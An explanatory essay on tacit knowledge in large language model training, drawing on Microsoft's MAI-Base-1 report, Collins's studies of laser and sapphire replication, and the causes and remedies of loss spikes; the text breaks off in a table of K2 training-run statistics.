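# Tacit knowledge and unwritten know-how in large-scale model training

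## What training a large model involves and what goes unwritten

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers set up a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, then train it by running an automatic procedure that changes those numbers until the function predicts well. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised processors (GPUs), trillions of words and a team that knows how to keep everything working. Developers publish a good deal about how they do it, but some of their working knowledge remains unpublished. Companies keep some of it secret, and some of it is tacit knowledge, which people use successfully but have not put into words, or cannot.

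Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) documents at unusual length the development of MAI-Base-1, the model underneath Microsoft's first reasoning model. The result was good but not the best of its time. Based on published benchmarks, The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) placed the finished system roughly level with V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Microsoft has since developed a successor, MAI-Base-2, which has nearly three times as many parameters, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider. MAI-Base-1 is still the better guide for following a project from start to finish.

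### How a model learns from text

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters that may be whole words or fragments. MAI-Base-1 has a fixed vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities.

The training software measures how well the model predicts each token by taking the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and recording −ln p. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero. The loss is the average of these values over all positions in the text, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

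It does so with the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the parameters. In its simplest form the rule is

new value = old value − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. Too large a learning rate and the steps overshoot; too small and the run wastes weeks. Microsoft AI used a common refinement, AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step accordingly. The text that the model processes between one update and the next is a batch. For MAI-Base-1 a batch held 134 million tokens, so 30 trillion tokens of training came to roughly 224,000 updates. The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters: the developer chooses them, and the training procedure does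 not learn them from the data.

### One project from corpus to finished model

Work begins with the corpus. Microsoft AI collected web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code, and had about 29 trillion distinct tokens after cleaning. Cleaning is fiddly. Off-the-shelf tools for extracting text from web pages often drop the mathematics and code but keep the surrounding prose, so engineers wrote special extractors for important sites. For Wikipedia, the team got better results from the raw markup than from the cleaned-up text, although the markup was about three times as long. The team then removed duplicates, including template-generated pages and independently written solutions to the same programming exercise. Finally, it set the data mixture, which is the share of training that each kind of text receives. Code made up 54.6% of the mixture. Training used the mathematical texts more than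 five times each on average and left out about half of the general web text.

The architecture specifies which operations the function performs, in what order and at what size. MAI-Base-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 78 layers. Every second layer contains 512 parallel sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through 8 of them. The model therefore has two sizes: 962 billion parameters in total (which Microsoft rounds to one trillion) and about 35 billion active for any one token. The active parameters largely determine how much computation the model needs. Hardware also affects the architecture. The team changed the size of the experts' inputs because a communication library required a multiple of 512. When an earlier version went from 192 experts to 512 and from 4,096 processors to 8,192, training fell from 22% of the hardware's theoretical speed to about 16%, and engineers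 had to rework the software to raise it to 20%.

Developers use experiments as well as theory to choose the mixture and the layout. They run ablations, controlled experiments that change one part of the recipe and measure the effect, on proxy runs, which are small training runs that stand in for the large one. Microsoft AI built a "ladder" of designs from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. For the existing recipe, it fitted a curve of loss against computation. It then trained a changed recipe at several sizes and calculated how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1.3 means that the old recipe would have needed 30% more computation. The team adopted changes whose advantage persisted as the models grew, and measured the next change against the new baseline. For the data mixture alone, it trained several thousand small models.

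Pretraining comes next and is the longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. The learning rate rose to 0.0002 over the first 12 billion tokens, then fell smoothly to a tenth of that. Because hardware fails often at this scale, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters, the optimizer's state and everything else needed for a restart. Microsoft AI reports that it lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns and that 90% of the run was useful, which implies that the run lasted about three weeks. Six and a half of the lost hours were spent repeating steps after returning to an earlier checkpoint. The loss jumped several times near the start and recovered each time without intervention.

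Mid-training continues the same way on more carefully chosen text. Here it covered a further 3.55 trillion tokens, 55% code and 35% science and mathematics, and increased the amount of text the model can process at once from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000.

At this point, the model can continue a document, but it does not yet reason through a problem or follow instructions reliably. Reinforcement learning trains it to do both. In Microsoft's setup, the model wrote up to 128 answers to each problem, a program or another AI model scored them, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. The team trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for being helpful and safe. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' answers and gave that model a final, light round of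 reinforcement learning to produce MAI-Thinking-1.

Evaluation runs through the whole project, though most descriptions put it last. During pretraining, Microsoft AI measured the loss on nearly 40 private collections of text and combined the results into one score, with half the weight on code. It preferred this to exam questions because exam scores turned out to be sensitive to small details. For example, one well-known programming test mixes two conventions for ending a line, and a model's score can depend on how it handles the mixture. Developers return to exams at the end, when outsiders want to compare models. MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and people compared its answers side by side with those of rival models.

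### Why know-how matters

People who train models tend to object when a project is described as a procedure that anyone with the money could follow. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide from Hugging Face, which builds and hosts open models, opens with the complaint that published reports "only show what worked". On this account, the reports omit the night spent on a faulty data loader, the dead ends, and the decision to restart a run after a trillion tokens, which Hugging Face made while training a small model of its own. Even Microsoft's detailed report has similar gaps. It gives a setting of 0.15 for dropout, a technique that randomly blanks part of the model's internal signals during training, and notes that such a high value is not standard practice but helped in small experiments. A reader can copy the number, but the report does not record how many others the team tried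 or what made someone think of trying it.

A newcomer can learn to use most software by trial and error, but recovering this sort of missing knowledge that way is expensive with large models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. At two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final runs took about 12% and 23%. These estimates have wide margins of error and cover only three companies, but in each case most of the money went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A competitor who already knew what worked could skip much of that. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, puts OpenAI's commitment for computing of all kinds in 2026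 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. The largest runs are also slow. Microsoft's took three weeks, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give three months or more for current training runs, so even a rich developer gets few attempts in a year.

Feedback also comes late. While working on an earlier generation, Microsoft AI trained two models that differed only in their data mixture, one heavy in science and mathematics and the other heavy in code. Small runs had indicated that the science-heavy mixture would do better on a test of scientific text. At 23 billion active parameters it did at first, but partway through a run of about 20 trillion tokens the code-heavy model overtook it and finished ahead. The team suspects the cause was two scientific sources full of near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the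 science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other, and which were useful to a small model but contained little new for a larger one. Measured roughly by active parameters times tokens, training the two models took nearly nine-tenths as much computation as the main run of MAI-Base-1. Some other choices can only be judged after a later stage of training. The team stopped lowering the learning rate at a tenth of its peak, rather than the more common hundredth, because models trained that way did better after reinforcement learning.

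Design choices also interact. A mixture-of-experts model needs a way to spread tokens evenly over its experts, and Microsoft AI found that the best method could depend on whether each expert had a limit on the tokens it accepts, even a generous one. Adding experts that every token passes through made a large difference when every layer had experts, but almost none in the alternating layout that the team chose. Testing each choice by itself can therefore mislead, and testing every combination is impractical because twenty yes-or-no decisions already make over a million combinations. A good part of the skill is knowing which changes are most likely to matter. Hugging Face advises teams to start from a recipe that has worked for someone else, change one thing at a time, and focus their experiments on those changes.

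In its training guide, Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than a team that trains one a year. This is practitioners' judgement, not a measurement. But Hugging Face also thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could probably now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Evidently, much of what people learn from experience does pass into public recipes and software.

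How much of this knowledge gets passed on probably differs from skill to skill. The most visible skill is keeping a run stable, since an unstable run can destroy weeks of work in an afternoon. Developers must also choose the settings for a run they can afford only once, and choose the data mixture using small models that may rank the options wrongly. They must find bugs, including silent ones that make training worse without causing a crash or a warning. During a run, they have to judge from the loss curve and early evaluations whether to continue. Reinforcement learning also has its own failures. In Microsoft's early attempts, tiny numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them sometimes built up until the run collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often did not help, because the parameters were already damaged.

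### The question

Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress need AI to take over only one line of work, AI research. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems as good as expert researchers help build better successors, which then do the same. They say this could sharply speed up progress on existing hardware. They think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, but they acknowledge that data are lacking on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Training large models is a candidate, which raises the question of whether automating it requires an AI that can learn almost anything. If much of the skill comes from a kind of apprenticeship, sitting through runs beside people who have watched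 earlier ones fail, a system might need general learning ability to acquire it. That means becoming competent in an unfamiliar domain from limited experience, as a capable new employee does. Such a system could presumably learn most other jobs as well, so AI research would be no shortcut. If the skill can instead be learned from written rules, cheap experiments and plentiful practice, a much narrower system would be enough.

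## How sociologists of science have studied tacit knowledge

Sociologists have studied this kind of apprenticeship for half a century, mostly in physics laboratories. They took the idea of tacit knowledge from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and his first example was recognizing a face. As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand, or even a million, but usually cannot say how they do it. Polanyi then considered the police Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness assembles a likeness. The kit lets the witness show others the face, but only because the witness can compare each drawing with the remembered face, which the kit gives no instructions for doing.

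Polanyi also held that all knowledge ultimately depends on tacit knowledge, since somebody has to understand a written rule and apply it. The British sociologist Harry Collins, who did most to turn the idea into a research subject, notes in *Codes, Signs and the Explicit* that "tacit" in ordinary English describes what people have not said, whereas Polanyi used it for what they cannot say. Much of the later argument comes from confusing the two meanings. To separate them, it helps to look at cases in which somebody tried to pass on a skill and others could see whether the attempt worked.

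### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere of pressure, because at higher pressures the electric current tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians sent the current across the tube in pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

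In the summer of 1971, Collins set out to find everyone in Britain who was trying to copy the laser. He asked each laboratory to name the others and found seven, two run by the government and five in universities. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country found no others. He interviewed people at all seven and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a copy worked.

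In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reports that nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited and telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. In four of the twelve transfers he traced, somebody had gone to work elsewhere for a long period. Interviewees twice described failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the particulars but had never built the device. One British group, outside the original seven, built what it took to be an exact replica of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

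Secrecy was part of the explanation. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and that this was deliberate. University laboratories feared that larger rivals would take their ideas, so they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

The rest came from the experts not knowing which details mattered, rather than from secrecy. One of the inventors had four mutually contradictory theories of how the improved version worked. Its electrodes needed a particular curved shape, which the source laboratory passed on as a set of equations, giving the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory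 used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these versions worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that talking to each other could have saved the British laboratories perhaps six months and £2,000.

He did not claim that learning from print was impossible, since a laboratory could always reinvent the laser. One British and one French laboratory had come within six months of the Canadians on the improved version. He chose a new experimental field because its tacit knowledge would be easy to see, so his results cannot show how common the problem is in science generally.

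### Measuring sapphire

Collins's later case involved a measurement that only one group in the world could make. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how long it rings after being struck. A good bell has a high Q. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q to reduce noise. A team at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had reported for about twenty years that sapphire's Q reached 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 none of them got above 100 million.

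The experiment is harder than it sounds. A researcher hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and records how quickly the vibration fades. Energy also leaks into the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and every leak lowers the reading. Almost any mistake therefore produces a poor result, and a group that gets one cannot easily tell whether the crystal or its own technique is to blame.

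Collins followed the Glasgow group in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). In the summer of 1998, its members spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q measurement. The Glasgow group then worked for three weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left, and tried hanging it in twenty different ways without success. Checkhov then checked his notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. He returned the next summer with another crystal, and in mid-June 1999, after another week of long days, they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford without a Russian present.

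The Glasgow physicists had learned mostly small things from Checkhov. He used fine Chinese silk thread where they had used steel piano wire. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made it less likely that thread and crystal would vibrate at matching frequencies. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time of about two and a half hours. He repeatedly adjusted the clamp by tiny amounts. The thread also needed a little grease, which he supplied by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted this method and found that only some of them had suitable skin. They said that the most important thing they learned was patience. They had been inclined to accept a value after several runs gave the same result, whereas Checkhov would go on for days before he believed it.

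Some of this was already in print, but without any indication that it was important. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues mentions a film of fat between the thread and the crystal and suggests pork fat. It also contains a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, which a reader could easily take for a schematic diagram.

Collins says tacit knowledge was only partly responsible for the twenty-year delay. The Cold War kept the two communities apart, and Western physicists suspected that the Russians had special crystals grown for military use, an impression the Russians did nothing to correct. Western groups had been trying for only part of that time, and they succeeded about a year after the visits began. An Australian group also briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the result independently, using tungsten wire.

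Based on the case, Collins recommended that papers show how hard a result was to get by stating how many months and attempts the first success took and how many attempts a practised team still needs. He calls this a "second order measure of skill". A newcomer can use it to judge whether ten failures are a reason to stop, though it does not teach the technique.

### Two ways of sorting it

In the 2001 paper, Collins defined tacit knowledge broadly, as whatever scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot or have not put into formulas, diagrams or instructions, and divided it into five classes. The examples of concealed and unrecognized knowledge below come from the laser study.

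| Class | Why writing fails to carry it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The expert holds a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | A laser builder answers a visitor's questions and volunteers nothing |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different variables, so neither mentions the one that matters | Glasgow hung its crystals on long threads, Moscow on very short ones |
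| Ostensive knowledge | Words and pictures are too coarse, and someone has to point, demonstrate or let the learner feel | How the band of grease on the crystal should look |
| Unrecognized knowledge | The expert does something important without realising it, and a visitor copies the habit | One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that builders then thought insignificant |
| Uncognized knowledge | People have the ability without knowing how they do it | Speaking one's native language in well-formed phrases |

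Real cases can fall into more than one class. Collins put the greasing of the thread under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. He found no uncognized knowledge in the sapphire work, because the physicists in Moscow and Glasgow already shared the general habits of experimental physics. The first class is secrecy, which he admits holds little philosophical interest. It is also the easiest to deal with. An editorial in Nature likewise argues that journals can print more detail, but that it is much harder to pass on something that neither teacher nor pupil realised was important.

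Knowledge can also move from one class to another. Collins describes several ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. In conversation, people may mention things that had seemed too obvious to say. Scientists may work out why a habit works, after which anyone can write it down. An unexplained skill can spread from person to person until a whole community has it. Someone can also build the procedure into a machine that others only have to switch on, as two Canadian firms did when they began to manufacture TEA lasers.

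In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reclassified tacit knowledge by what prevents it from being made explicit. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but the relation between the people involved prevents this, for example because they are rivals or because one does not know what the other lacks. The first four classes of 2001 largely belong here, and the banister rail is a fair example. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. The usual example is riding a bicycle. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balancing, and an engineer might build a machine that follows the equations, but reading them does not teach a person to ride.

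Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Taber, who reviewed the book, explains that Collins thinks of individuals as parasites feeding on the knowledge in the society around them. Language is the clearest example. Another is riding a bicycle through city traffic, which requires a sense of what other road users expect, and those expectations vary by place and change over time. Collins thought that, for the foreseeable future, only actions that require such social understanding would resist every attempt to make them explicit. If he is right, a skill that rests on relational tacit knowledge is much easier to make explicit than its reputation suggests.

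Pinch (2013), who had worked with Collins on the skills of veterinary surgeons, questioned some of the examples Collins used in this scheme and the conclusions he drew from them. The laser and sapphire studies support the relational class well, because Collins could see which detail had been missing and watch the result change once the researchers had it. They offer much less evidence about the collective class, for which he relies mainly on philosophical argument about language.

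### Can a skill die out?

Skill that exists only in people should disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using the historical record and interviews with weapons designers. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, the weapons would have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. The textbooks would survive, but starting again would be closer to inventing the weapons a second time than to copying them.

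Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is how long other countries took to copy the atomic bomb. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the first American design from a spy, and the state's highest priority, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the original and brought first-hand experience home. Presumably each had seen only part of the work, since the design laboratory at Los Alamos alone ended up needing several thousand staff. The two sociologists acknowledge, though, that much of the Soviet effort went into producing material in a country devastated by war, so the four years do not measure the missing skill alone.

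By the 1990s the American laboratories had also codified a great deal of knowledge, in design programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that human judgement was still necessary, and MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced designers in the United States at no more than a few dozen. Experts have an interest in seeming irreplaceable, which is a reason to discount their testimony somewhat. Nobody had yet observed the skill being lost and measured how long it took to recover, so MacKenzie and Spinardi were predicting the effects of losing it from the difficulty of copying it. They allowed that people willing to take short cuts and accept a cruder result might succeed reasonably quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats lost skill as one part of a larger unravelling that also involves materials and institutions.

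Tacit skill can decline even while everyone stays employed. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents an economic model in which novices acquire tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and become as good as that expert. In the model, automating entry-level tasks raises output at first but can slow later growth, because the best experts then need fewer novices and some newcomers learn from weaker experts. The model assumes that people acquire tacit skill only by working beside an expert, so its results are not evidence for that claim.

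### The economists' reply

Some economists doubt that much of this knowledge is really tacit. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that people often call knowledge tacit when it is merely uncodified, and has stayed that way because writing it down would take more effort than it saved. Suppose a procedure takes ten days to document properly and saves each new reader two. A manual isn't worth writing for a team that expects three newcomers, but it is for a field that expects three hundred. Codification also becomes more worthwhile when a technology stops changing every few months, since the manual stays correct for longer. They add that a group may appear to work by intuition when its members learned the written rules long ago and no longer look at them.

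The later history of the laser partly supports them. The first articles were claims to priority and taught readers very little. Within about four years, however, a technical journal had printed full instructions, with scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special cutting tool. So most of the knowledge could be written down once somebody had a reason to do it. Yet when an American university laboratory set out to follow the instructions, it first telephoned their authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call it changed the material of the electrodes.

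A weakness of the argument is that it treats codification as a decision. An expert can weigh the cost of writing down a trick she knows she uses, but not a habit she has never noticed. Someone must first discover that the habit matters, which in model training means running ablations. The economists can include this research in the cost of codification, but nobody can estimate that cost beforehand. The argument also doesn't answer Polanyi's objection that readers must already know enough to use a manual, however complete it is. Collins similarly argues that engineers can learn how a device works by taking it apart only if they could nearly have built it themselves.

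### Three tests

These studies suggest ways to find out how much of a skill is tacit without having to settle the philosophy.

One way to test whether text alone suffices is to give competent newcomers everything in writing, keep them from talking to anyone who has done the work, and see whether they succeed. If they do, the text and their general training together contain what is needed, but a failure may only mean that the text is bad. Details were held back from the early laser articles, so the failures of people who relied on them are weak evidence about what words can convey. A fair test needs a document written to teach and newcomers whose background is known, since a text that is enough for a specialist can be useless to a beginner.

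**Does contact with practitioners help?** The Glasgow group failed before Checkhov's visits and succeeded during one. This is good evidence that the group learned something from Checkhov, although it had also had another year of practice. But visits can reveal secrets as readily as they transmit skills. One way to tell the two apart is to have a willing expert answer questions in writing. Anything the expert can explain this way had only been withheld or left unrecorded. If the newcomer still needs to work alongside the expert, the missing part is more likely something that the expert has to show or does not know she is doing. The laser study also suggests that information alone is not enough, since the intermediaries who failed to pass on the skill knew the details but lacked the practice.

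The clearest evidence of whether skill is lost when people leave would come from a group that kept its documents, software and equipment but lost its experienced staff. If the remaining members carry on much as before, the know-how they needed had been codified. If they have to relearn the job, the time this takes, compared with the time it took originally, gives a rough measure of how much know-how only the departed staff had. Departures to a competitor are harder to interpret because experienced staff take their employer's secrets with them as well as their own judgement. A rival that hires them and quickly catches up may have needed only the secrets.

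## Keeping a pretraining run stable

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. Some spikes pass within a few steps and do no harm, while others ruin the run. Developers have to prevent the harmful ones or notice them in time to return to an undamaged checkpoint. At first they relied on improvised fixes, with no agreed theory of why these worked. They have since turned much of this know-how into formulas, standard components and monitoring programs.

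### How Adam can make a step too large

Most of the models in this section use the optimizer Adam or its close variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

It then changes the parameter by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in the run.

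Dividing by √v lets every parameter move by up to about η per step, whether its gradients are usually large or small. This works as long as v reflects the current size of the gradients, but v is an average over roughly the last 1/(1 − β2) steps. That is 1,000 steps at the common default of β2 = 0.999, 20 at 0.95, and about 13 at 0.925, the value Microsoft AI used for MAI-Base-1.

Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then jumps to 1 and stays there. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, m adjusts much faster than v, and about twelve steps after the jump the update is more than six times η. With Microsoft's values, β1 = 0.95 and β2 = 0.925, v adjusts faster than m and the update never exceeds η.

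Adam's loss can also spike without any such jump. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) produced spikes on the simple quadratic loss ½θ². The gradient there is θ, so plain gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − η at each step. θ shrinks towards zero if η is below 2, but above 2 each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it began. In Adam, η/√v takes the place of η, and averaging the gradient raises the limit from 2 to 2(1 + β1)/(1 − β1), which is 38 for β1 = 0.9. As training succeeds, the gradient approaches zero, v shrinks with it and η/√v rises. At every learning rate tested, the loss fell steadily until this ratio reached about 38, then rose sharply.

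The delay in v makes the overshoot worse. In one run with β2 = 0.99, training crossed the stability limit at step 782 and the gradient began to grow. But the gradient was still so small compared with v that v kept falling until step 845, so the updates grew when they needed to shrink. The gradient then became large enough to raise v, and the loss recovered. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely and the loss only oscillated.

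In a real network, the curvature of the loss varies with direction and changes during training. An earlier hypothesis blamed spikes on this curvature, which may increase as the loss falls. The parabola has constant curvature, so it shows that Adam can cause a spike by itself, although Bai and colleagues expect the two causes to act together in large models. They found that the loss rises when the curvature along the gradient, after Adam's rescaling, exceeds the limit. In a transformer with 10 million parameters, this measure stayed above the limit for three consecutive steps at all seven spikes. In one with 187 million, lowering β2 from 0.999 made spikes rarer. Calculating the measure for much larger models takes a lot of compute, so it is not yet a practical way to detect spikes in a frontier run.

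### Growing scores, crowded experts and rounding

Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on earlier ones. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each earlier token. It scores each earlier token by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Nothing in this calculation limits the size of the scores. If one score exceeds another by 11, its weight is about 60,000 times as large, so a token can end up drawing almost entirely on one earlier token. Steadily growing attention scores are a known source of spikes.

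The model's last layer, the output head, also uses softmax. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. During training, Adam makes the average logit drift because it divides the gradients of different parameters by different amounts. The drift itself would do no harm in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

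But training software usually does most of its arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, while between 128 and 256 they are 1 apart. The format can distinguish a logit of 0.1 from one of 0.4, but if drift adds 200 to both, both round to 200.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, linked this rounding error to a failure they call a time-bomb spike, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length, then the loss climbs and does not recover. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount for that size, and varied the number format of the output head. Runs that used 16-bit numbers throughout the head failed first. Runs that stored the head's parameters in 32 bits but calculated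 in 16 failed later. All five runs that used 32 bits for both stayed stable to the end. Before each failure, the rounding error in the logits had grown by orders of magnitude.

This is good evidence that rounding causes the failure, at least in these models. But the models were tiny, and their peak learning rate of 0.1 was 500 times that of MAI-Base-1. Small models tolerate higher learning rates, but Chen and colleagues chose a higher rate than normal to provoke spikes. They acknowledge that spikes in large models may behave differently.

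Mixture-of-experts models can also become unstable when too many tokens go to a few experts. Microsoft AI found that the early spikes of MAI-Base-1 mostly affected code and coincided with this imbalance, though something else may have caused both. The team found one cause of imbalance that occurs at the very start of training. An untrained attention layer roughly averages the preceding tokens, which makes them look alike, so the model tends to send them all to the same experts. In one example, the busiest expert received about four times the average load. Setting the attention layers' output to zero at the start reduced this to about 1.6 times and improved the trained models.

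### From improvised fixes to standard parts

The developers of early large models mostly dealt with loss spikes after they happened. Chen and colleagues recount that in projects such as Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT and the Falcon models, developers returned to earlier checkpoints, skipped the text near a spike or adjusted the learning rate. They could keep a run going this way without knowing why a spike had occurred.

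Skipping text makes most sense if the text causes the loss spikes. Google's team tested this with PaLM by replaying the batches that had preceded a spike from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. The state of the model or optimizer must therefore have mattered as well as the text. In small models, Chen and colleagues likewise found that skipping the batch that triggered a short spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next one. Excluding high-loss tokens, as few as 0.2% of the total, suppressed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well.

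Other remedies limit quantities that tend to grow too large. Query-key normalization rescales each query and key so that its entries have a root mean square of 1. In MAI-Base-1, each query and key has 128 entries, so their dot product is at most 128, and the usual division by √128 limits the score to about 11.3. Learned scaling factors can raise this limit, but scores no longer grow simply because the queries and keys do.

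Google's team introduced z-loss in PaLM to restrain the output logits. It adds

λ · (ln Z)²

to the loss, where Z is the sum of e raised to each logit and λ is typically 0.0001. Adding a constant to every logit adds the same constant to ln Z, so z-loss penalizes drift that the ordinary loss does not register. The penalty is 0.01 when ln Z is 10 and 1 when it is 100, about as large as the whole training loss of some current models.

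Google's Gemma 2 controls the logits differently, by passing them through a function whose output cannot exceed a fixed value. Another method, μ-centering, subtracts the average output vector after each update, which keeps the mean logit at zero. Chen and colleagues proposed switching the output head alone to a simpler optimizer that does not cause the drift. In their 28-million-parameter models, z-loss, μ-centering and the simpler optimizer all prevented time-bomb spikes and kept the rounding error small. These results offer a plausible explanation of why runaway logits ruin a run, which developers had lacked in full despite using z-loss for years.

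Microsoft AI addressed the rounding directly by using 32-bit numbers in MAI-Base-1 for the attention scores, the scores that assign tokens to experts, the final logits and the multiplication that produces them. Many of the model's other large multiplications use 8-bit numbers. Using 32 bits in the output head takes the most compute of the remedies Chen and colleagues compared, because that multiplication is one of the largest in the model.

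Gradient clipping is an older and more general safeguard. It scales down the whole gradient when its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit, usually 1. This reduces the effect of one bad batch, but it doesn't directly limit Adam's step, which also depends on a running average of past squared gradients. Developers of mixture-of-experts models also add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, to keep tokens from crowding into a few of them. Microsoft AI found that counting tokens over the whole batch, rather than separately on each group of processors, mattered much more than the penalty's exact formula.

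A newcomer can add most of these parts by following a short description, so this know-how is now largely written down. Runs that use these parts still have spikes, however.

### What recent runs recorded

The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes its training logs, so outsiders can see how often its runs went wrong. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on a 70-billion-parameter model, describes an automatic spike detector that reacts only if every loss in a window of recent steps is above one threshold and the highest is above another. The first condition filters out brief jumps, and the second filters out a loss that is somewhat high but steady. One version of the detector, with a short window and low thresholds, messages engineers. Another, with a longer window and higher thresholds, restarts the run from the latest checkpoint before the spike.

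The team rolls back for wide spikes because it has seen them sometimes harm the model's later performance. It leaves narrow spikes alone, even tall ones, because they often correct themselves and every restart uses computation.

To count spikes afterwards, the team measures how far each loss lies above the median of recent losses, taken over about 1% of the run. It divides this distance by the typical size of recent fluctuations and flags a spike if the ratio exceeds 5. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives similar counts for six later models. In the table, the final path is the sequence of steps that produced the finished model, and discarded branches are stretches of training that the team abandoned when it returned to a checkpoint. A rollback means going back more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints. The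 team trained the largest model in two phases with different data.

| Model | Steps | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
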